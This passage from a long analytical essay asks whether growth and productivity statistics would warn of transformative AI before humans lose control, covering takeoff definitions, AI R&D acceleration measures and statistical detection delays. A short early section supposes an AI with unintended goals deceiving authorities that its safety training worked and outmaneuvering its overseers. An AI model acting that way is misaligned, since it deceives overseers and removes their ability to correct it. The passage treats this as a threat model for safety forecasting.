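point of no return = arrival of AI that can end human control + time it takes to do so

Suppose AI that could automate much of the economy arrives in 2028 and takes five years to spread, so that growth speeds up in 2033. If AI that could outmaneuver its overseers arrives in 2030 and takes a year to do so, the point of no return comes in 2031, before the faster growth, even though the economically useful AI arrived first. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could also come as growth accelerates or years afterward. But anyone who relies on growth as a warning needs a reason to expect it before the point of no return.

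### How people could lose control while growth was normal

An AI system that cost $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might consider it a cheap strategist. Raising world growth would also require new factories and robots, which take years to build. A political or military struggle can end sooner, as it did when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

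An AI system with goals its developers did not intend might not need to fight anyone. If its safety training had failed, it could try to convince the authorities that the training had worked. Some respected people would probably already believe that, so the system would only have to support them.

People could also bring about the point of no return using AI that has no goals of its own. A company that dismissed the risks might use its AI to win the public argument about them, or persuasive AI might damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer agree on safeguards. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems to themselves, so the AI that could have raised growth never reached the market. Or AI might speed up research so much that laboratories built several better generations of AI before the first useful products were widely adopted.

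Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for these scenarios, and listing many ways to lose control does not show that any of them is likely. AI can also be useful in far more ways than it can take control, which is a reason to expect some extra growth first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth would require automating an unusually large part of human work, perhaps 30 percent, and that AI able to do that much might also be able to take over. This reply gets some support from Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, in which automating about a third of the economy raises output only modestly. AI could therefore be very capable while growth was still within its historical range.

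### European conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, while world output was still following its old trend. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760, and growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. Someone in Mexico or Java watching world output for signs of trouble would have seen none.

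The precedent shows that power can shift without growth. It is weak evidence that a single technology would shift power before it raised growth, because the sailing ships and guns that won those territories were not the steam engines and mechanized factories that later raised growth. The conquest was also far from finished in 1700. Britain took control of most of India after 1757, and European states divided up most of Africa in the late nineteenth century, when industrial growth was well under way. For those places, the point of no return may have come during the acceleration or after it.

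Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. One commenter on a forum version of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, came to think that the Industrial Revolution supported part of the argument less than it had seemed to.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more warning from economic growth. He wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that weaker AI systems should already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds very powerful ones. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group, reports Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output should likewise double in eight years before it doubles in two.

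Output grows about 9 percent a year if it doubles in eight years and about 19 percent if it doubles in four. World output now grows about 3 percent a year, so either rate would clearly exceed an ordinary boom. If Christiano is right, growth statistics would provide a few years' warning of the most extreme growth, even after publication delays.

The author of the online essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* finds it hard to picture AI showing up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. A reply to the essay works through an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human work:

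output = human output + AI output

If human output stays constant and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in the year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. The table compares this case with one in which human output is also constant but AI output grows eightfold every year.

| Growth in total output | AI output triples every year | AI output grows eightfold every year |
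|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2% | 0% |
| Year 2 | 7% | 0.2% |
| Year 3 | 20% | 2% |
| Year 4 | 50% | 14% |
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Years 1–4 combined | 98% | 17% |

If AI output triples every year, total output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth of even half a percent a year would complete the doubling. A government that treated 7 percent growth as an alarm would have about two years, minus the publication delay, before the year of 100 percent growth began. If AI output grows eightfold every year, only year four looks unusual, and total output doubles in year five.

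In this model, takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense only if AI output grows no faster than about threefold a year. Recent growth rates fall on both sides of that threshold. Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI GDP grew about 2.5-fold in 2025 in current dollars. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Young industries often cannot sustain their early growth rates, and a fast takeoff would require AI output to keep growing more than about threefold a year until it rivaled the output of all human workers.

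Kokotajlo objects that a gradual acceleration would not help if it started after the point of no return. In one of the essay's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and trains an AI that is as capable as a person and costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralize its opponents but too expensive to change the economy much. World output later doubles over four years, as Christiano's definition requires, but by then people have lost control.

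Regulation could also keep growth low. The short post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will prevent AI from transforming housing or medicine. Very strong AI could then exist without making everybody rich, and GDP would show little sign of it.

### A laboratory's share of GDP

AI companies' research on AI could speed up enormously without much effect on national output. If a laboratory spends $20 billion a year on research, that research accounts for about 0.06 percent of the roughly $31 trillion the American economy produces each year.

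If AI let the laboratory do twice as much research with the same $20 billion, recorded GDP would not change, because statisticians usually value such research at cost, as they do software that a firm writes for itself. Even if they counted the extra research in full, GDP would rise only 0.06 percent, too little to stand out from ordinary revisions.

The research would affect national output mostly through customers, once the laboratory released better models and firms reorganized their work around them. By then the laboratory might have trained several more generations of models. People who hold this view therefore want to measure AI systems and AI research directly.

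### Capability indexes

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and estimates both from all the scores together. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI had earlier calculated that the top score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024.

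No score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous or can run a laboratory, so observers look for changes in how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. The acceleration began around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training models for those conditions.

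Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to see whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

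Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The published estimate also relies on unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

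In a comment on METR's findings, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause, pointing out that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method, in which case the acceleration would not show that AI was doing the research.

A new training method might raise the pace of AI progress once, whereas AI that improves AI could keep raising it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this feedback loop: better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort that produces better models. Davidson thinks that a doubling of speed without much more computing power rules out the strongest versions of the weak-link argument, at least for AI research. But a shortage of computing power for experiments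 could slow the loop later.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers apply reinforcement learning. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures and proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure.

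In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Cunningham at METR to analyze the results of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This is equivalent to perplexity falling by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

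The break is large, but it may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. gw does not claim to have proved this but treats it as the default explanation. If gw is right, much of the jump is delayed progress, and loss should soon fall more slowly again.

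Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything that models learn after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's and calls loss an excellent research tool that has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development.

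The opposite problem appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the capability indexes did not. A government watching loss would have seen an alarm that one watching the indexes might have missed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain the gap in a research note of December 5. They suggested that models differ in how well they use long answers, but this has not been confirmed.

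### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR also measures AI by how long people take to do the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed experts on various tasks, then had AI models attempt them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. For example, a model that succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

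Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

The measure stops working once models can do nearly every task in the collection, because the results show only that the horizon is longer than the longest tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and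 easily cost more than $1 million. That is cheap for a government, but the work also takes time, and models keep improving meanwhile.

Success on a test can also overstate how useful a model is. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard automated test. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

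This gap matters more for some warnings than for others. An AI needs good judgment to replace a manager, so test scores may overstate how soon AI will raise productivity. But an attacker trying to break into a computer network knows immediately whether an attempt worked, and AI has improved fastest on tasks with clear results.

### How much of AI research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

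Anthropic based the 26 percent on ratings by its own models. If those models overstated AI's contribution, the figure would be too high, though a constant bias could not explain such a steep rise. The share also does not measure how much faster research has become, since Claude might lead the easier work while people remain the bottleneck on the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

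1. Capability depends on algorithms and on computing power, and AI research mainly improves the algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, progress is proportional to √(work × computing power). With the same computing power, the amount of work would have to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
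3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after months of faster progress the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But the calculation assumes that METR is right about the acceleration and about AI's part in it. Staff are also poor judges of their own speed. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

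The amount of code a company writes has similar problems. Anthropic reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa inferred that AI had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed. One reader responded that extra code lets a company test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Companies also choose what to publish. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration of progress below a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated from one of that version's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The difference mattered because Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration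 was a doubling due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, moved its forecast dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress a great deal. Previously, the author who expected it soonest put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. The authors put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

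The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is much the same kind of evidence used in the rest of this debate, so the forecast is not independent confirmation. If the forecast is right, AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers before the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first TFP figures for 2027, which on its usual schedule would appear around March 2028.

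## How long it takes to recognize a change in productivity growth

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent two quarters later. The underlying trend surely changed much less. Storms, strikes and sampling error affect the figures for both output and hours, so the quarterly productivity figure contains noise from both. A government will often be wrong if it infers a new trend from a few good quarters, but waiting for a long run of them means recognizing a real change late.

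### How many quarters a test needs

Suppose annual trend growth suddenly rises by δ percentage points. Each quarter's annualized growth rate differs from the trend by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Averaging *n* quarters reduces the standard deviation to σ/√*n*.

If the government sounds an alarm only when this average exceeds the old trend by 1.65σ/√*n*, luck alone will set it off 5 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of catching a real change, the new trend has to be another 0.84σ/√*n* above that line. Adding the two distances and solving for *n* gives:

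quarters needed = (2.49 × σ ÷ δ)²

Because of the square, a change half as large takes four times as long to detect.

Quarterly growth rates for 2023 to 2025, which exclude the pandemic, give an estimate of the noise. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of March 5, 2026, these twelve rates average 2.8 percent and have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A sample this small is compatible with a true σ from about 1.4 to 3.4, so the table also shows the wait for σ = 3.

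| Rise in trend growth | Wait if σ = 2 | Wait if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points, as from the 2010s to the 2020s | 51 quarters (13 years) | 114 quarters (28 years) |
| 1 point | 25 quarters (6 years) | 56 quarters (14 years) |
| 1.5 points, as in the boom after 1995 | 11 quarters (3 years) | 25 quarters (6 years) |
| 3 points | 3 quarters | 6 or 7 quarters |
| 10 points | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

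A ten-point jump would be obvious in the first release that included it. The test could take more than eight years to confirm a one-point rise, even though that would be a major economic event by ordinary standards.

Growth might also rise gradually. If it started at 2 percent and doubled every three years, the same test with σ = 2 would take about four years to detect the change. By then growth would be about 5 percent, and it would reach 20 percent about six years later. If growth doubled every six months, the test would take about five quarters. After the publication delay, less than four months would remain before growth reached 20 percent.

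### What the formula leaves out

These waits are mostly too short, because the formula assumes that the government knows the old trend exactly, when it has to estimate that trend from noisy data. American productivity grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year over the 48 quarters from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. Allowing for the uncertainty in that average roughly doubles the wait to recognize a one-point rise, from 25 quarters to 51 (with σ = 2). With fewer than about 25 quarters of earlier data, no amount of new data would be enough to recognize a rise of that size.

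The formula also assumes that the government knows when the change began. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, measured growth from the beginning of 2023, when it started to accelerate, and found an annual rate of 2.7 percent. Measured from the end of 2019, the rate through 2025 was 2.2 percent. Choosing the starting point after seeing the data makes any pickup look more convincing than it is. In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much stricter the test should be when someone searches for the most likely date. In a standard two-sided test, the new average has to differ from the old one by about 3 standard errors instead of 2.

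Another assumption is that each quarter's noise is independent of the last. If strong quarters tend to follow strong quarters, as they may in a recovery, each additional quarter adds less information. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighboring quarters, recognizing a change takes nearly twice as long. Growth rates for 2023 to 2025 were almost uncorrelated from one quarter to the next, but those years did not include a recession.

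Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier gives a smoother series, but the smoothing can create a false impression of a trend. This measure of productivity growth rose through 2025, from 2.0 to 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8 percent. Consecutive figures share three of their four quarters of growth, so one strong quarter raises four figures in a row. By the third quarter of 2026, growth over the year was back to 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

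### Figures that change after publication

The quarterly estimates also change after their first release:

| Quarter | First estimate of annualized growth | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.4% | 3.3%, 4.1%, then 4.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

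The lower figure for late 2025 comes from Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3*. The 2.1 percent for the second quarter of 2026 is less certain because it comes from a market commentator's post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), but it fits the official growth rate for the year to the third quarter.

These revisions, from the first estimate to the latest, are typically about 1 point. If they were independent, they would lengthen the wait by about 25 percent, because the ordinary quarterly noise is about twice as large. Revisions that go the same way for many quarters are a bigger problem. In March 2026, the bureau lowered its estimates of hours for six consecutive quarters and added a strong fourth quarter to the data. Together, these changes raised its figure for average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2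 percent, so the pickup from the previous cycle's 1.5 percent grew from 0.5 to 0.7 points. With σ = 2, that cuts the wait to confirm the pickup from 99 quarters to 51.

Revisions to GDP can have a similar effect. The first estimate of GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.4 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). On November 25 the BEA raised it to 4.3 percent (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The productivity growth of 3.6 percent that Newsroom America reported on November 5 was based on the lower estimate.

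If the whole revision belongs to nonfarm business, about 76 percent of GDP, and hours stay the same, the sector's output growth rises by 0.9 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.2 points, and its productivity growth rises to about 4.8 percent. With an old trend of 1.5 percent and noise of 2 points, a single-quarter alarm would go off at 4.8 percent. The revision would therefore move the quarter from well below the threshold to right on it, even though actual production hadn't changed. Productivity growth also passed that threshold in the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, and both times it fell below 1 percent within two quarters.

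Much of the revision to investment came from software. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), the main reason was new producer-price data, which the BEA uses to adjust software investment for inflation. So part of the apparent acceleration depends on a software price index, which is hard to get right when AI is changing the cost of making software.

### Two counts of British hours

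British estimates of hours worked differ even more. On November 17, 2026, the ONS published its first productivity release based on a new method of estimating hours, along with figures from the old method, which was based on the Labour Force Survey of households. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 8.8 percent above its 2019 average by the new method and 3.4 percent above it by the old one. Both figures use the same output data, but the household survey gives a higher estimate of hours.

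Over about seven years, that is annual growth of either 1.2 or 0.5 percent. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the American pickup. More quarters of data would not show which figure is right, because the averaging in the detection formula removes random noise but not a persistent error in counting hours.

Comparing a figure from the old series for one quarter with a figure from the new series for the next could make productivity appear to jump about 5 percent in three months. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles warn against mixing the series, and the ONS has recalculated the new one back to 1997 to make this unnecessary. By the new method, output per hour rose 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, after rising 4.1 percent the year before. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles also cite a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that AI adoption may partly explain Britain's recent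 strong growth in output. A reader who saw that explanation alongside the new productivity figures could easily attribute to AI a difference caused by the change in how hours are counted.

### Three turning points and how long people took to see them

American productivity growth has clearly changed direction three times since the Second World War. Economists never agreed all at once, so the dates when they recognized each change are approximate.

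| Change | Trend growth before and after | When it was widely recognized | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown after 1973 | 2.8% to 1.5% | 1977–79 | 4–6 years |
| Acceleration from about 1995 | 1.5% to nearly 3% | 1999–2000 | 4–5 years |
| Slowdown after about 2004 | Nearly 3% to 1.5% | Early 2010s | At least 6 years |

For changes of about 1.5 points, the formula gives a wait of three to six years, close to the actual waits in the first two cases.

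The oil shock and deep recession of 1973 to 1975 made the first slowdown hard to recognize, since productivity normally falls in a recession and then recovers. Some economists had become concerned early, including Nordhaus, who published *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* in 1972 about weaker growth since the mid-1960s. But official estimates of how much the economy could produce stayed too high for years. The president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate in January 1977 and again by 1979. The estimates were wrong mainly because of the trend they assumed, and later revisions to output data explain fairly little of the error. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that this error led the Federal Reserve to see spare capacity that did not exist and to keep interest rates too low, which worsened inflation.

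Revisions mattered much more in the 1990s. In October 1999 the BEA began to count business software as investment, which raised recorded growth in output and productivity. Earlier that year the economist Robert Gordon could still argue that nearly all the acceleration came from making computers and other durable goods. The boom was about half over by 2000, when two influential studies, one by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel and the other by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, found a broader acceleration and attributed much of it to information technology.

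The slowdown after 2004 took longest to recognize. Early estimates of productivity growth in the middle of the decade were later revised down, and then the financial crisis obscured the trend. Firms cut hours faster than output in 2009, so productivity surged while the underlying trend was weak. In the early 2010s, John Fernald's research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco helped establish that the slowdown had begun before the crisis.

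*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) compared economists' long-run forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s with those of a statistical filter that used only the data available at the time and updated its estimate of the trend with each new figure. The filter's forecasts tracked the economists' very closely, so much of the delay in recognizing changes in productivity growth came from the data rather than from economists' stubbornness.

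### Greenspan's inference

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, is the best-known example of someone who recognized faster productivity growth before the official statistics showed it. In September 1996 unemployment was low, and several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Official productivity growth was weak, but Greenspan argued that actual growth had to be faster, and the committee left rates unchanged. Unemployment fell further, to about 4 percent in 2000, with little inflation, and the revised data now show the acceleration.

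The reasoning used an accounting relationship:

productivity growth ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in labor's share of income

Suppose pay rises 3.5 percent, prices rise 1.5 percent, and labor's share of income falls by half a percent because profits are growing. Productivity must have risen about 2.5 percent. A lower official figure would mean one of the other numbers was wrong.

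The official figures follow the same relationship, so they are not enough to detect the error. Greenspan needed outside evidence and found it in companies' strong profits, their orders for high-technology equipment and executives' reports that they could not raise prices. He also suspected that official price indexes overstated inflation in services. Two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, found that the official data implied a long decline in productivity across parts of the service sector, which was hard to believe because the businesses were profitable.

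This finding was good evidence that the statistics were wrong, but weaker evidence of a boom, because an error of constant size would not have hidden an acceleration. Inflation was also low for other reasons, including a strong dollar, cheap imports and slower growth in the cost of health insurance. Greenspan could have been right about interest rates even if productivity had not accelerated.

Greenspan's method would probably have failed after 2004. Syverson found that profits and other capital income were unusually high in those years, so similar reasoning would have suggested that the boom was continuing just as productivity growth slowed. Greenspan's bet in 1996 therefore seems to have been intelligent but also lucky. The same bet would be harder to make in 2026. Profits are high again, but the price of American business output rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent in the second quarter,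 and the 1996 argument relied on stable prices.

### Models that switch between two trends

James Kahn and Robert Rich tried to make this kind of inference systematic in *Tracking the New Economy* (2007). Their model assumes that the economy is always in either a fast-growth or a slow-growth regime and occasionally switches between them. Besides productivity, it uses hourly pay and consumption, both adjusted for inflation, because all three follow the same long-run trend in standard growth theory. Workers' pay should rise with what they produce, and households should spend more if they expect to be richer. Each series has its own noise, so a change that appears in all of them is more likely to be real. The model also uses a measure of hours worked to help separate the business cycle from the trend.

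The model updates the probability of each regime every quarter. A much simpler version, with productivity alone and no switching, shows how this works. Suppose the slow trend is 1.5 percent, the fast trend is 3 percent and σ is 2. After each quarter:

new odds of fast regime = old odds × e^(0.375 × (growth − 2.25))

The 2.25 is the midpoint between the two trends. A quarter with 5 percent growth multiplies the odds of the fast regime by 2.8, and a quarter with zero growth multiplies them by 0.43. If the odds were even at the beginning of 2023, the 15 quarters through the third quarter of 2026 raise the probability of the fast regime to about 90 percent. Replacing the last quarter's 3.6 percent growth with 4.8 percent raises it to about 93 percent.

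That result is less conclusive than it looks, because it depends on both the initial probability and the start date. Someone who began with a 20 percent probability would end at about 69 percent. Growth from the end of 2019 through 2025 averaged 2.2 percent, which is so close to the midpoint between the two regimes' growth rates that those six years barely favor either one. The conventional significance test also depends on how the start date was chosen. Average growth over the same 15 quarters was about 2.6 percent, or 2.2 standard errors above the old trend of 1.5 percent. That is statistically significant if early 2023 was chosen in advance, but not if it was found by searching for the date that gave the strongest result.

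The other series in Kahn and Rich's approach give mixed evidence of faster productivity growth. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose an average of only 1.3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while productivity rose 2.4 percent. Consumer spending has been stronger, growing at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026 by the estimate Rainey reported, while hours have barely grown. If AI raised productivity while moving income from workers to owners of capital, pay could permanently stop following the productivity trend, and the model could misclassify a real acceleration as noise.

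Regime-switching models have had mixed success in real time. Kahn and Rich reported in a 2006 article, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, that their model could detect a change within a year or two, and that the trend remained strong despite recent weak data. When they later applied the model to revised figures and additional years of data, the result reversed, indicating that the economy was almost certainly in the slow regime by early 2005.

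A model with two regimes also cannot detect a third. If trend growth rose to 10 percent, the model would assign a probability of nearly 100 percent to the fast regime and forecast growth of about 3 percent. An economist could add a regime for transformative AI, but would have to choose its growth rate and starting probability with no historical example to estimate them from.

### Two false alarms

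American productivity grew at an annual rate of 10.6 percent in the second quarter of 2020, revised from 10.1, according to investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020). This was more than four standard deviations above the old trend (with σ = 2), far above any reasonable threshold for an alarm. But the economy was in lockdown, and GDP was shrinking at an annual rate of roughly 30 percent.

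Productivity rose largely because low-paid workers in restaurants, shops and hotels lost their jobs. Suppose 60 workers each produce $80 an hour and 40 workers each produce $20, for an average of $56. If half of the second group stop working, measured productivity rises 16 percent, to $65, although nobody works any better and total output has fallen. The process reversed as people returned to work. According to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Revised Slightly Higher in Q3* (2022), productivity fell at annual rates of 5.9 and 4.1 percent in the first two quarters of 2022. For 2022 as a whole, it fell 1.5 percent.

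Checking output would have exposed this false alarm immediately, but it would not have helped in Ireland, where output itself appeared to soar. In July 2016 the Irish statistical office reported that GDP had grown 26 percent in 2015, well above Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold for a singularity. GDP grew this much mainly because multinational companies had moved valuable intellectual property, such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries, so profits from goods made and sold elsewhere counted as Irish output. Employment grew only a few percent, so measured productivity jumped as well.

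Ireland's statistical office responded by publishing a modified measure of national income that removes much of the effect. An AI company could cause a similar jump by transferring ownership of its models to a small country, since a model is intellectual property too. The detection formula would not filter out this kind of error, because a 20-point rise is too large to be classified as noise. Economists would have to find out whether the people and machines in that country had produced the extra output.

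## Whether AI explains the American productivity pickup

American output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson's calculation for the Economic Innovation Group. The latest official figures are consistent with the faster pace. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Newsroom America reported, and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

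Productivity growth of 2.1 percent matches the American average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of August 2026. The pickup therefore looks like a return to normal after an unusually weak decade. It could have come from the disappearance of an old obstacle or from a new technology.

### Why estimates of the pickup differ

The size of the pickup depends on the starting date. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives three growth rates for American productivity up to the first quarter of 2026: 2.9 percent over the latest year, 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and 1.4 percent a year since early 2021. The last rate is low because measured productivity was temporarily high in early 2021, when many low-paid people were still out of work.

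The growth rate also depends on which periods are compared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew 2.8 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. In the same release, the annual average grew only 2.2 percent, according to CME Group's *US*. That figure compares all of 2025 with all of 2024, so a spurt late in 2025 has little effect on it.

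Economists also choose different earlier periods for comparison. Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, uses 2013 to 2019 in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Brynjolfsson compared 2025 with the decade before it in a newspaper article that Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, summarized. These choices double the size of the change that needs explaining:

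| Source | Earlier growth | Recent growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.5%, end of 2007 to end of 2019 | 2.1%, end of 2019 to mid-2026 | 0.6 points |
| Syverson, for the Economic Innovation Group | 1.5%, 2010s | 2.2%, since mid-2022 | 0.7 points |
| CSIS | 1.3%, 2013 to 2019 | 2.4%, since 2022 | 1.1 points |
| Brynjolfsson, as reported by Ma | 1.4%, past decade | 2.7%, 2025 | 1.3 points |

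### Brynjolfsson's case for AI

Brynjolfsson's article appeared in the *Financial Times* in February 2026, under the headline "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible." The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent. Such strong output growth with so few additional workers implied that productivity was rising quickly, and Brynjolfsson put the increase at about 2.7 percent for the year.

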